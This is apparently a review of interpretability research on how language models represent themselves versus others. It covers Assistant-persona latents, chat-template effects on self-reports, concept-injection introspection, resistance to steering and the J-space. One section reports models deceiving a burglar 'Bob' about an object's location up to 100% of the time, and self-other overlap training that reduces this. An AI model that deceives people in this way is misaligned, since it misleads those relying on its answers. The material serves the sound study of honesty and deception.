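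At each of three layers, the researchers started with the latents active at "you", "I" and the tokens between turns. They kept those that were consistently active, differed between settings and, for most positions, were robust to rewording of the prompt. They then steered with each latent, had another language model describe the effects and discarded latents whose effects were inconsistent. This left 108 latents at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22.

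Only 15 of these latents made the output more like the Assistant's. Some made the model stop playing a persona and comment on how it would play that persona. Others added habits such as offering help, or changed what the speaker claimed to be. One latent at layer 22 seems to represent Gemma as a language model made by Google. It was active in 11–68% of samples for each persona but almost never in stories. A latent for comforting the user was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona.

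Another latent, at layer 9, did almost the reverse. It was active in only 4% of Assistant samples, but in all the stories and nearly all the samples for three of the personas. It was active in 45% of samples for the English teacher, whose style is closest to the Assistant's. Suppressing it made the model sound like an assistant trying to portray a character. In the Assistant setting, it was most often active when users expressed stress or anger, and some of those replies included stage directions.

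Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona is the Assistant with something added, while a character in a story lacks the Assistant's core. The comforting latent is weak evidence for this. Users in the Assistant and persona settings express emotions to the model, but in the story setting they only ask for a story, so there is nobody to comfort. The Gemma latent is better evidence because telling the model "You are a dog" doesn't mention Gemma. However, the latents associated with the Assistant were most active for the robot, so some of them may respond to machines in general.

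In all three settings, Gemma wrote the output in the Assistant's turn, so any difference between the settings must come from something else, such as who is speaking, what kind of text the model is writing or which facts about itself are relevant. The researchers also discarded latents that were about equally active in every setting, which would include latents that only mark the Assistant's turn.

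### What models say about themselves

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) found that a model's answers about what it is depend on the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. This complicates using such answers to learn which facts a model represents about itself. Maczan gave eight open chat models questions such as what it feels like to be them, with and without the template, then used a language model to check each answer for disclaimers ("I'm just an AI") and for claims of experience ("I feel").

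| Condition | Disclaimers | Claims of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no template | 12% | 5.5% |
| Chat model, no template | 36% | 15% |
| Chat model, with template | 53% | 1% |

The template changed the answers in the same direction in all eight models, although the facts about each model stayed the same. Without the template, the prompt doesn't identify the next speaker as the Assistant, so the model may continue the text as another speaker, such as an AI in a science fiction story. One of Gemma's replies without the template described a "ceaseless river of data flowing through me". The template may therefore change which speaker the model writes as, rather than what the model represents about itself.

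Maczan also computed a disclaimer direction in three of the models, from the average difference between activations when they were disclaiming and when they weren't. Adding it at a middle layer without the template raised the rate of disclaimers to about the level with the template, or higher:

| Model | No template | No template, direction added | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% |
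| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% |

This shows that the direction can reproduce the template's effect, but not that the template works through it. To test that, researchers could block the direction while the template is in place. Subtracting the direction reduced disclaimers in all three models. But in Qwen it reduced them by only 10 percentage points, while adding a random direction of the same length reduced them by 25, so the Qwen result is hard to interpret.

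Disclaimers and claims of experience aren't opposite ends of one scale. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.17–0.44, whereas opposite directions would have −1, and reducing disclaimers mostly left claims of experience unchanged. An SAE could therefore have separate latents for the two. Either kind of latent might look like a self-model, even if it only controls how the model talks.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a broader definition in an older study, *From Imitation to Introspection*. They looked for internal representations of ten concepts that they associate with self-consciousness. One was situational awareness, which includes a model's information about its own identity and about whether it is being trained or tested. They found traces of all ten in the activations but had difficulty improving the models' performance by editing those activations. Several of the concepts,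 such as planning and deception, can also apply to others, so finding them doesn't show that a model has a self-model.

### Pushing self and other together

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to weaken the boundary between self and other rather than look for it. They drew on empathy research showing that unusually altruistic people have more overlap between the brain's responses to their own experiences and to other people's. They reasoned that a model might deceive less if it represented others more as it represents itself.

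Their training uses pairs of prompts. One says that "you" intend to steal an item and asks which room "you" would recommend to "yourself". The other says that Bob intends to steal it and asks which room "you" would recommend to Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the outputs of one attention layer on the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SOO}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{other}} \rVert_2^2$$

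Here $n$ is the number of values compared. The loss doesn't mention honesty or say which room is correct.

In the test, the model and a burglar named Bob both want an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks where it is. Sending him to the room with a cheap object counts as deception.

| Model | Deception before training | With a request to be honest | After training |
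|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

These are large reductions, and general performance fell only slightly in the two bigger models. But the training prompts closely resemble the test. A thief recommending a room to itself would choose the one with the expensive object. If the prompt about Bob produces the same internal state, the model will name that room for Bob too. The model may just have learned to ignore who the recommendation is for.

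The effect of the training carried over to different stories in the two larger models, but only partly in Mistral. In a treasure hunt story, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. In an escape room story, it fell to below 7% in the larger models and to 59% in Mistral. The larger models had therefore learned something more general than a response to the wording of the original story.

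If a model fully merged self and other, it should confuse Bob's beliefs with its own. In a story that tested this, Bob and the model had seen the same object in different places. When asked where Bob thought the object was, the trained models were still right 95–100% of the time.

The internal measurements don't show clearly what training changed. In Gemma, the average difference between self and other activations across the MLP layers was 0.527 both before and after training, although deception fell by about 90 percentage points. The researchers then looked at the attention layers, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.7, but this evidence is weaker because they chose that measure after the first had shown no change.

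A better test would replace the model in the burglar story with a third person, Alice, who knows where the object is and wants to keep it from Bob. If the trained model also predicted that Alice would tell Bob the truth, the training probably changed how the model handles advice between any two people. Researchers could also repeat Li and colleagues' test with identical messages. If a trained model could still identify its own messages, the training would not have removed its mark for the Assistant role.

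*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) criticises the method for relying on intuition and on correctly identifying the activations that represent self and other. The four senses show why this identification is hard. In the training prompts, "you" refers to the model as the person addressed, but the prompts don't vary the role or who produced the text, so we have little reason to expect the loss to affect every kind of self-representation.

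*VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of loss for another purpose. It asks a model to write an example that follows or violates a principle, clears the conversation, then asks the model to judge the example. In one Qwen model, 29% of the judgements differed from what the model had been asked to write. Most such disagreements don't seem to reflect a difference between judging oneself and judging others. In a blind audit of 200 disagreements across models, 82% arose because the example didn't match the request, and 15% because the model misjudged an example that did.

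They then trained three small models with an overlap loss, meant to bring the activations for writing and judging closer together. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised accuracy on examples that violated a principle by 5, 18 and 4 percentage points. Compared with a control that used the same weighting but no overlap loss, the gains were 19, 0.3 and 3 points, so the loss helped one model a lot and another hardly at all. The loss also aligned two tasks done by the same model, so even a consistent gain wouldn't show that it had merged the model's representations of self and other.

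### Latents for each kind of self

To find out which kind of self a latent represents, researchers have to vary one and keep the others fixed:

| Sense of "self" | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Current speaker | which character says "I" | the turn and the author |
| Assistant role | the role markers around a message | every word of the message |
| Text the model produced | whether this model, another chat model or a person wrote the text | role, topic and length |
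| Facts about the model | whether a statement is true of this model or of another one | role, speaker and author |

A latent for one sense should respond to the change in its own row and not to the changes in the others. For example, a latent for the current speaker's anger should be active when an angry character speaks and inactive when a calm one does, even if neither is the Assistant. A latent for the Assistant role should stay active throughout their dialogue if the model is writing it, and be inactive when the same dialogue appears in a user's message.

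Latents for facts about the model need a further check. A latent for "Gemma is a model made by Google" could be active whenever a text mentions Gemma, like a latent for a fact about any other product. To be part of a self-model, it also has to be active when someone asks Gemma "Who made you?" without using the name. Replacing it with a latent for "Llama is a model made by Meta" should then change Gemma's answer to that question, but not its answer to "Who made Gemma?".

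Removing a latent should also impair only the ability it is thought to support. For example, asking Li and colleagues' edited models who made them would show whether the mark for the Assistant role is separate from facts about the model.

Authorship may be the hardest of the four to isolate, because models trained in similar ways write in similar styles. A latent that is active on Llama's replies but not on human writing could be detecting the shared style. It would be a much better candidate for an authorship latent if it also stayed inactive on other chat models' replies of the same length to the same questions.

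## How models detect and correct their own internal states

To test whether a model notices its own internal states, researchers need to check its reports against something they know is in its activations. In concept injection, they add a representation of a chosen concept to those activations.

### Injecting a known concept

The all-capitals injection was a single example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. For a more systematic test, Lindsey made vectors for 50 random words. The vector for "dust" was Claude's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" minus the average for other words. The rest of the procedure was the same. A trial counted as a success only if Claude said yes before mentioning the word, named the concept, and wrote coherently. Injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network.

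Most trials failed. After an injection of "ocean", Claude replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had clearly affected the reply. When the injection was too strong, Claude often talked about the concept as if it were really present, or wrote nonsense.

Trials without an injection are essential because a model might claim to detect something every time. Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect something in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred.

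Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Claude unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The rate of "yes" answers didn't rise, which suggests that the vectors don't make "yes" more likely whatever the question. In another test, the prompt invited Claude to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Claude still reported the injection in 18% of trials, close to the usual 20%, which suggests that it doesn't claim to detect a thought just as a way to talk about the injected concept, such as dust.

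Random vectors were much harder to notice. Claude noticed none until they were as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and only nine in 100 at that size. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, two of 50 replies suggested that Claude had noticed the injection.

### When a report counts as introspective

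Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct. | A model claims to know something that it doesn't. |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different description. | A model says it is a transformer only because it learned to say so. |
| Internality | The state affects the description directly, not through text the model has already written. | A model rereads its replies and sees that it keeps mentioning bread. |
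| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in this state. | A vector makes "love" more likely, and the model completes "I am thinking about" with that word. |

Successful injection trials meet the first three criteria. Lindsey didn't show the fourth directly, but a vector for "dust" has no obvious connection to the word "yes", so Claude probably needs some intermediate representation that something is unusual, though it could be a very simple one.

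Another of Lindsey's experiments tests a more natural use of the same ability. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place reply, such as "bread", in Claude's turn, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector at the tokens before the reply, Claude more often said it was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect. Claude therefore seems to use its earlier activations when judging whether a reply was its own. The experiment worked best at a layer just over halfway through the network, so Claude probably uses a different mechanism here from the one that detects injected thoughts.

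### Evidence carriers and gates

In March 2026, Macar and colleagues traced how the chat version of Gemma 3 27B detects concepts injected into its activations. They injected 500 concepts after layer 37 of 62, and the model detected about 39% of them, with no false alarms. Removing whole attention layers had little effect on detection. The MLP at layer 45 had the largest effect. Replacing its output with the average from trials without an injection lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

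To look inside the MLPs, the researchers used transcoders rather than SAEs. They ranked the transcoder latents by how strongly each one pushes the model towards answering "No" rather than "Yes", and took the top 200 as candidate "gates". Many of these latents are most active when no concept vector has been injected, and become less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector is added or subtracted.

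A single latent that reads along one direction can't behave like this, because it would rise on one side of zero and fall on the other. Two earlier latents can produce the pattern together. Suppose one responds to a positive amount $s$ of the injected direction, the other responds to a negative amount, and both suppress the gate:

$$g = 3 - \max(0, s) - \max(0, -s) = 3 - |s|$$

The gate's value is 3 without an injection and 1 when $s$ is 2 or −2. Macar and colleagues call the earlier latents "evidence carriers". An injection can point in a huge number of directions, and they found hundreds of thousands of carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection.

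The arrangement also helps explain why no single direction accounts for detection. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors, once with each sign. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of the pairs. If detection depended on how far a vector extended along one direction, the model could detect at most one.

When the researchers reset the top-ranked gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They call this ablation, but it generally turns the gates back on, whereas setting them to zero would turn them off. When they gave the gates their values from injection trials but injected nothing, the model reported detecting a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the 200 latents that most promote "Yes" had no meaningful effect. The model seems to answer "No" by default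 and to detect an injection when something turns that default off.

Resetting the gates had less effect on how often the model named the right concept. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, the reset lowered this rate from 57.7% to 46.2%.

Individual carriers matter much less than gates. For six example concepts, removing all the carriers connected to the most important gate raised its activation from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950, but removing only the top-ranked carriers lowered detection modestly. Some carriers are specific to a concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections or informal transitions. The gates tend to be active in or just before negative answers. Someone who searched for latents with labels about self-awareness would probably miss both carriers and gates.

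### What post-training adds

To find out when this ability develops, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses, it still couldn't distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. It could first do so after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

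The researchers then repeated this stage themselves, starting from the fine-tuned model and using 5,000 pairs of responses. A positive score means that the model claimed to detect a thought more often when there was one:

| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 points |
| Imitating only the preferred responses | −13.5 points |
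| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 points |

The model needed training that compared good responses with bad ones, not just examples of good ones. The type of data was less important, since training on any one type produced a positive score. In Gemma, the most important gate responded much more weakly to injections before post-training, so post-training seems to develop the gate rather than just reveal it. However, training models to refuse requests also seems to make them report fewer real injections.

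Chat models may detect more than they report. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that, when added to Gemma's activations, made the model answer correctly about 400 concepts. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points without causing any false alarms. The researchers think it mainly makes the model more assertive in reporting what it has already detected.

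### Reporting where the injection was

The experiments by Lindsey and by Macar and colleagues relied on a language model to judge free-form answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this by asking a question with 11 possible answers. They showed a model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or say "none", and they took whichever answer had the highest score as the model's first token. These are averages over six ways of labelling the words:

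| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, and injecting random vectors of the same size gave lower accuracy than that. But the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials, so the table overstates the models' accuracy on a typical concept. Llama also named a position in 37% of trials without an injection.

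Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. One or two "router" heads in each model affect which position it names, and 32 "gate" heads in earlier layers affect whether it names one at all. To separate the two roles, they took a run without an injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3–5%. When the gate heads had their normal outputs, the models often answered "none" even if the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection.

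This resembles the separation between noticing and naming in Gemma 3 27B, although the components are different. Macar and colleagues found that MLPs mattered and that no single attention head did. The tasks may explain the difference in components. In Lindsey's procedure, which Macar and colleagues build on, the injection continues while the model answers. Zou and colleagues injected the concept at a single earlier word, so attention heads had to carry the information to the position where the model answers. The two studies also use the word "gate" differently. Macar and colleagues use it for latents that favour "No" and become less active after an injection. Zou and colleagues use it for heads that an algorithm selected because patching them together changed whether the model named a position.

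Some critics see such results as ordinary anomaly detection. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations is introspective if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. This reply depends largely on the fourth criterion, for which the evidence is still indirect.

### When the prompt decides what a model reports

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking about it, so the model had to rely on information stored at earlier tokens. They then measured the probability that its next word would be "yes":

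| Prompt | Without an injection | With an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Question and a document about how a model could introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% |

These figures are average probabilities, not shares of written answers. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 39.9% every time and always chose the more likely word, it would always answer "no".

Information about the injection was present before the final layers. When the researchers applied the model's output matrix to earlier layers, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layers 58–62 of 64, then fell sharply. Researchers who checked only the model's answers could have missed this.

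The injection had almost no effect on factual questions with obvious answers, but it moved the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?". With some prompts, the probability moved more on those questions than on the question about the injection. Part of the injection's effect may therefore be to make the model less certain in general.

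The model could also partly identify which concept had been injected, which general uncertainty wouldn't explain. When it chose from a list of nine concepts, its choices carried 1.05 bits of information about the right one with the document and 0.61 bits without it. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits.

The document probably didn't help by teaching the model how introspection works. Qwen's accuracy was highest, at 84%, when the document was meaningless filler and the prompt included a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. The document about introspection lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. A low detection rate can therefore result from a poor prompt rather than a lack of information in the model.

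### Eleven latents that made no difference

None of these studies identified the mechanism with an SAE. An independent blogger tried to in Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, using an SAE with 262,144 latents at layer 22. The blogger compared trials in which the model detected an injection with trials in which it didn't, and selected 11 latents with large differences in activation. The latents' labels looked promising and included self-monitoring, emotional experience and uncertainty.

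Removing all 11 latents had no clear effect. The model detected 75% of injections without them, compared with 70% normally. Setting the latents to their typical values from successful trials, without injecting anything, didn't make the model more likely to report an injection either. It reported one in 35% of those trials, compared with about 49% normally.

This test could reveal little because the model reports a thought in 49% of trials without an injection, so a detection rate of 70% is only 21 points above its false-alarm rate. With 80 trials, the ablation result is uncertain by about nine points either way. The 11 latents could therefore have contributed a substantial part of the real signal without the blogger being able to see it.

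The blogger also edited only the last token at layer 22, two layers after the injection. In the larger Gemma, the layers just after the injection contain mostly evidence carriers, and removing a few of those makes little difference. If the smaller model works similarly, we should expect a negative result at layer 22 even if the model has a detection mechanism in later layers.

The test still illustrates a problem with choosing latents this way. A model that has detected an injection is about to write about an unusual experience, probably with some hedging. Latents for unusual experiences or hedging would therefore be more active in successful trials, even if they played no part in detecting the injection.

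### Recovering from unwanted steering

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), a larger SAE study, found a small effect. The researchers asked models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them with an unrelated SAE latent. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered with a latent for body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering continued throughout.

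A response counted as resisting the steering if the model explicitly started again and its last attempt was better than its first. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of 4,877 trials, while four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted.

McKenzie and colleagues looked for latents involved in resistance by comparing prompts paired with their own answers to prompts paired with answers to other questions, which gave them 26 latents. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the rate of resistance from 3.8% to 2.8%, or about 50 fewer responses. Removing random latents that were active about as often and as strongly gave a rate of 4.2%, so the drop doesn't come from removing just any 26 active latents. On 20 new prompts, removing the original 26 reduced resistance by 30–45%.

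The latents therefore contribute to self-correction, but most of it remains when they are removed. They may also serve different functions. About half are more active when an answer is off topic, as we would expect of latents that detect a problem. The others are about equally active on both kinds of answer or more active when the answer is on topic. Removing the latents that are more active for on-topic answers reduced resistance about as much as removing those that are more active for off-topic ones.

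The model can also correct itself by reading its own text, without detecting the steering in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of Llama the beginning of an off-topic response and let it continue. The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same prompts. A correction that a model makes after reading its own words does not meet Lindsey's internality criterion.

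What happens after the restart is harder to explain. With steering still on, the researchers compared three kinds of continuation and scored how relevant each was:

| Text before the continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of similar length | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text helps the model stay on topic, but the model's own correction helps about twice as much. The words of the correction might give clearer guidance than an ordinary passage, or the act of correcting might activate something that counteracts the steering. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

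### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) approaches self-report differently. Instead of looking for latents related to introspection, it asks which directions in the residual stream a model can put into words. It finds them with the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change at one layer affects the last layer:

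$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. Multiplying the result by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average across many contexts, to output "spider" either immediately or later.

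A vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of these directions could probably produce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the activations that are sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive coefficients. This is similar to an SAE's reconstruction, except that the dictionary comes from the model's vocabulary and every entry already has a name. The J-space part of an activation accounts for less than 10% of its variance.

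The researchers made concept vectors by Lindsey's method, split each into its J-space part (typically 6–7% of the variance) and the remainder, and injected the two parts separately at the same strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often reported the concept when they injected the J-space part, but rarely when they injected the remainder, even at several times that strength. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best copy J-space information between tokens lowered the rate of reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads in the same layers didn't lower it.

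The method selects directions by their effect on words, so some connection with reporting is built in. More surprisingly, the same directions also affect reasoning that Claude doesn't write down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude normally answers "8". After the researchers swapped its activation values along the directions for "spider" and "ant", it answered "6", although neither animal's name appeared in the question or answer.

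Claude relies on the J-space for some uses of a piece of information but not for others. Given a Spanish passage, Claude could name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When researchers swapped the J-space directions for "Spanish" and "French", its answers changed to "French" and "Victor Hugo". When asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must also represent the language outside the directions they edited.

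### What removing the J-space harms

For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token across a range of layers. They did not remove directions for words that Claude was already likely to say next, so that the edit would affect its reasoning more than its immediate output.

Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical and find an answer in a passage. It did much worse at translation, analogies, summaries, writing sonnets and questions that required an unstated intermediate step. On these tasks, Sonnet 4.5 with the strongest version of the edit performed well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Claude's performance on mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working, probably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

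The tasks Claude could still do mostly involve choosing or copying an answer, while those it did worse on mostly involve producing one, so some of the difference could come from how easily each task is disrupted. The Spanish passages are better evidence for a real division, because Claude needs the same fact about the text whether it names the language or continues the passage. None of the 14 tasks tested false beliefs, so the results don't show whether predicting where Anna will look for her keys depends on the J-space.

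The J-space sometimes contains what looks like a comment on Claude's own processing. The researchers told Claude to copy a sentence without thinking about something such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept almost always appeared in the J-space anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93%. In the base model, the figures were 30% and 17%, and neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

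This could mean that Claude notices its failure to suppress the thought. But suppression failed in nearly every trial, so there were almost no successes to compare with, and the words might instead be a reaction to the instruction itself. A better test would be to remove the forbidden concept from the J-space and check whether "damn" disappears too.

### Why descriptions of experience fall together

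The researchers also removed J-space directions while Claude described its stream of consciousness. They edited only the first third of the layers where the J-space seems to function, because larger edits made the responses incoherent. Claude still wrote fluently about its processing, but in a more detached and mechanical way. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all used language about experience much less often, whereas other edits of the same size had little effect.

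The same thing happened when Claude described other people, such as someone opening a letter from a person they haven't heard from in years, or someone waiting by the phone for news they dread. With the J-space directions removed, the descriptions were still detailed, but they read more like logs of events than accounts of what the experience was like. Stories also lost much of their language about experience, although their quality fell only slightly.

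One likely reason is that the J-space contains the concepts needed to describe an experience without clearly marking whose experience it is. While Claude described its own stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the ten strongest J-space words at 58% of the token positions and layers examined, and "feeling" at 17%. Both words could equally describe someone else, such as a person waiting by the phone. A list of active words doesn't show who is thinking or feeling, just as separate latents for Anna, Ben and belief don't show who holds the belief. Similarly, Claude uses the same emotion directions for whoever is speaking.

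The base model already has a J-space, and post-training only partly gives it the Assistant's point of view. In one example, the base and chat models read a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol and no longer felt any pain. Words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" were prominent in the chat model's J-space before the message ended, while the prominent words in the base model's were about the pain.

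Claude's descriptions of itself may draw on the same concepts it uses to imagine a character, so the experiment doesn't show that they come from observing its own states. The experiment doesn't rule out self-observation either, because an accurate report would also need words for thinking and feeling.

To test whether some J-space directions are specific to self-report, researchers could give Claude the same passage twice, once as a description of its own processing and once as a description of someone else's. They could then remove only the directions that are active in just one case. The directions for "thinking" and "feeling" would probably be active in both, so they would stay in place. If the removal impaired Claude's reports of injected concepts but not its descriptions of other people, that would suggest that some of the removed directions are specific to self-report.

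## How superposition complicates a division into separate parts

Superposition makes it difficult to remove the directions for self-report while keeping those for describing other people. When a model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, two sets of directions can overlap even if they share no direction, and removing one set then removes part of the other.

### Lists, subspaces and effects

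The simplest way to divide an SAE's latents is to make two lists, one for the model itself and one for other agents. A researcher could also divide the residual stream into two orthogonal subspaces, so that changing one doesn't affect the other. Or they could define the parts by their effects, so that removing one changes only what the model says about itself and removing the other changes only its predictions about other agents.

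Two lists of latents can have no latent in common and still span the same subspace. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the self list contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the list for other agents contains (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Each list spans the whole plane, so projecting out the self list would also remove everything the model represents about other agents.

Subtracting the latents' contributions can also go wrong. These are three exact descriptions of the activation (2.6, 0.8), and each uses two latents:

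| Latents used | Description |
|---|---|
| Self only | 2.6 (1, 0) + 0.8 (0, 1) |
| Other agents only | 2.2 (0.6, 0.8) + 1.6 (0.8, −0.6) |
| One from each list | 2 (1, 0) + 1 (0.6, 0.8) |

Depending on which description the SAE chooses, subtracting the self latents removes everything, nothing or something in between.

Perpendicular subspaces don't guarantee separate effects. Suppose one direction represents that the model knows where the keys are, with value $s$, and a perpendicular one represents that its partner doesn't, with value $o$. A later neuron that makes the model offer help might compute $\max(0, s + o - 1)$. If both values are 1, the neuron outputs 1, and removing either direction reduces this to 0, so the two removals would have the same effect on the model's behaviour.

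Directions that overlap can still have separate effects. If a model represents information about itself along (1, 0) and information about someone else along (0.6, 0.8), a later layer that reads along (1, −0.75) picks up the first but gets exactly zero from the second. The model can then use information about itself without interference from information about someone else.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers need different evidence to show what information a component carries, whether the model uses it, what the component does with it and how components depend on each other. In an example from neuroscience, mice had to remember a planned movement briefly. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both halves, it didn't recover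 before the mouse had to move. Each half could restore the other, so silencing them one at a time would have made both look less important than they were. Two groups of latents could support each other in the same way.

### How much room 4,096 dimensions leave

The largest SAE that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained for one of their embedding models has 131,072 latents in 4,096 dimensions, or 32 per dimension. At most 4,096 directions can all be perpendicular to each other, so the rest have to overlap with something. For $N$ directions of length one in $d$ dimensions, a result called the Welch bound gives the smallest possible value of the largest overlap $\mu$, measured as the absolute value of the cosine similarity:

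$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{131{,}072 - 4{,}096}{4{,}096 \times 131{,}071}} \approx 0.015$$

No arrangement of the directions can bring the largest overlap below 0.015, which is tiny. Random directions typically overlap by about 0.016, but with more than eight billion pairs, the largest overlap would be about 0.1.

Small overlaps add up when many latents are active, and this SAE uses up to 128 at a time. If 128 random directions each contribute one unit, the dot product of their sum with another random direction typically has a magnitude of about 0.18. A later layer can tolerate an error of this size when detecting a feature with a value of 1, but not one with a value of 0.2.

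Removing a whole subspace has a larger effect. Projecting out $k$ independent directions removes, on average, a share $k/d$ of the squared length of an unrelated random direction:

| Directions projected out of 4,096 | Average share of squared length removed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2% |
| 400 | 9.8% |
| 2,048 | 50% |
| 4,096 | 100% |

Li and colleagues edited only eight directions per layer, so their edits should have had little effect on unrelated features. Projecting out 400 latents with social labels would instead remove about a tenth of everything else the model represents at that point. Any damage to arithmetic or grammar could come from this general loss, so the control should remove the same number of independent directions. A set of 4,096 independent latents, one in 32 of the dictionary, would span the entire residual stream.

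Researchers also need to compare the overlap between two subspaces with the overlap expected by chance. If a self subspace and an other-agents subspace each had 400 dimensions and were otherwise random, the closest pair of directions between them would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.59. A researcher who found such a pair might conclude that the model uses a shared feature for itself and others, even though chance alone would produce that similarity.

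### Why features that occur together interfere more

Random directions are only a baseline, because training determines which features share dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were present. When all of them were always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

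A pair of opposite directions shows why superposition works for rare features. Suppose a network stores features $x_1$ and $x_2$ in a single number, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and recovers them as $\max(0, h)$ and $\max(0, -h)$. If only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. If both have the value 1, then $h = 0$ and the network recovers both as 0.

If two unrelated features are each present in 5% of texts, they occur together in only one text in 400, and the network loses the first feature in 5% of the texts that contain it. If they always occur together, it loses the first feature every time. Training therefore favours giving such features perpendicular directions when there is room. When there isn't, the toy networks tended to place them close together or merge them into one direction.

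Features for self and other often occur together, because almost every conversation has both a speaker and a listener. A feature for a user's anger often occurs with one for the Assistant's attempt to stay calm, but rarely with one for tax law. We should therefore expect a model with enough capacity to give features for self and other well-separated directions, as the nearly perpendicular speaker directions in Claude suggest.

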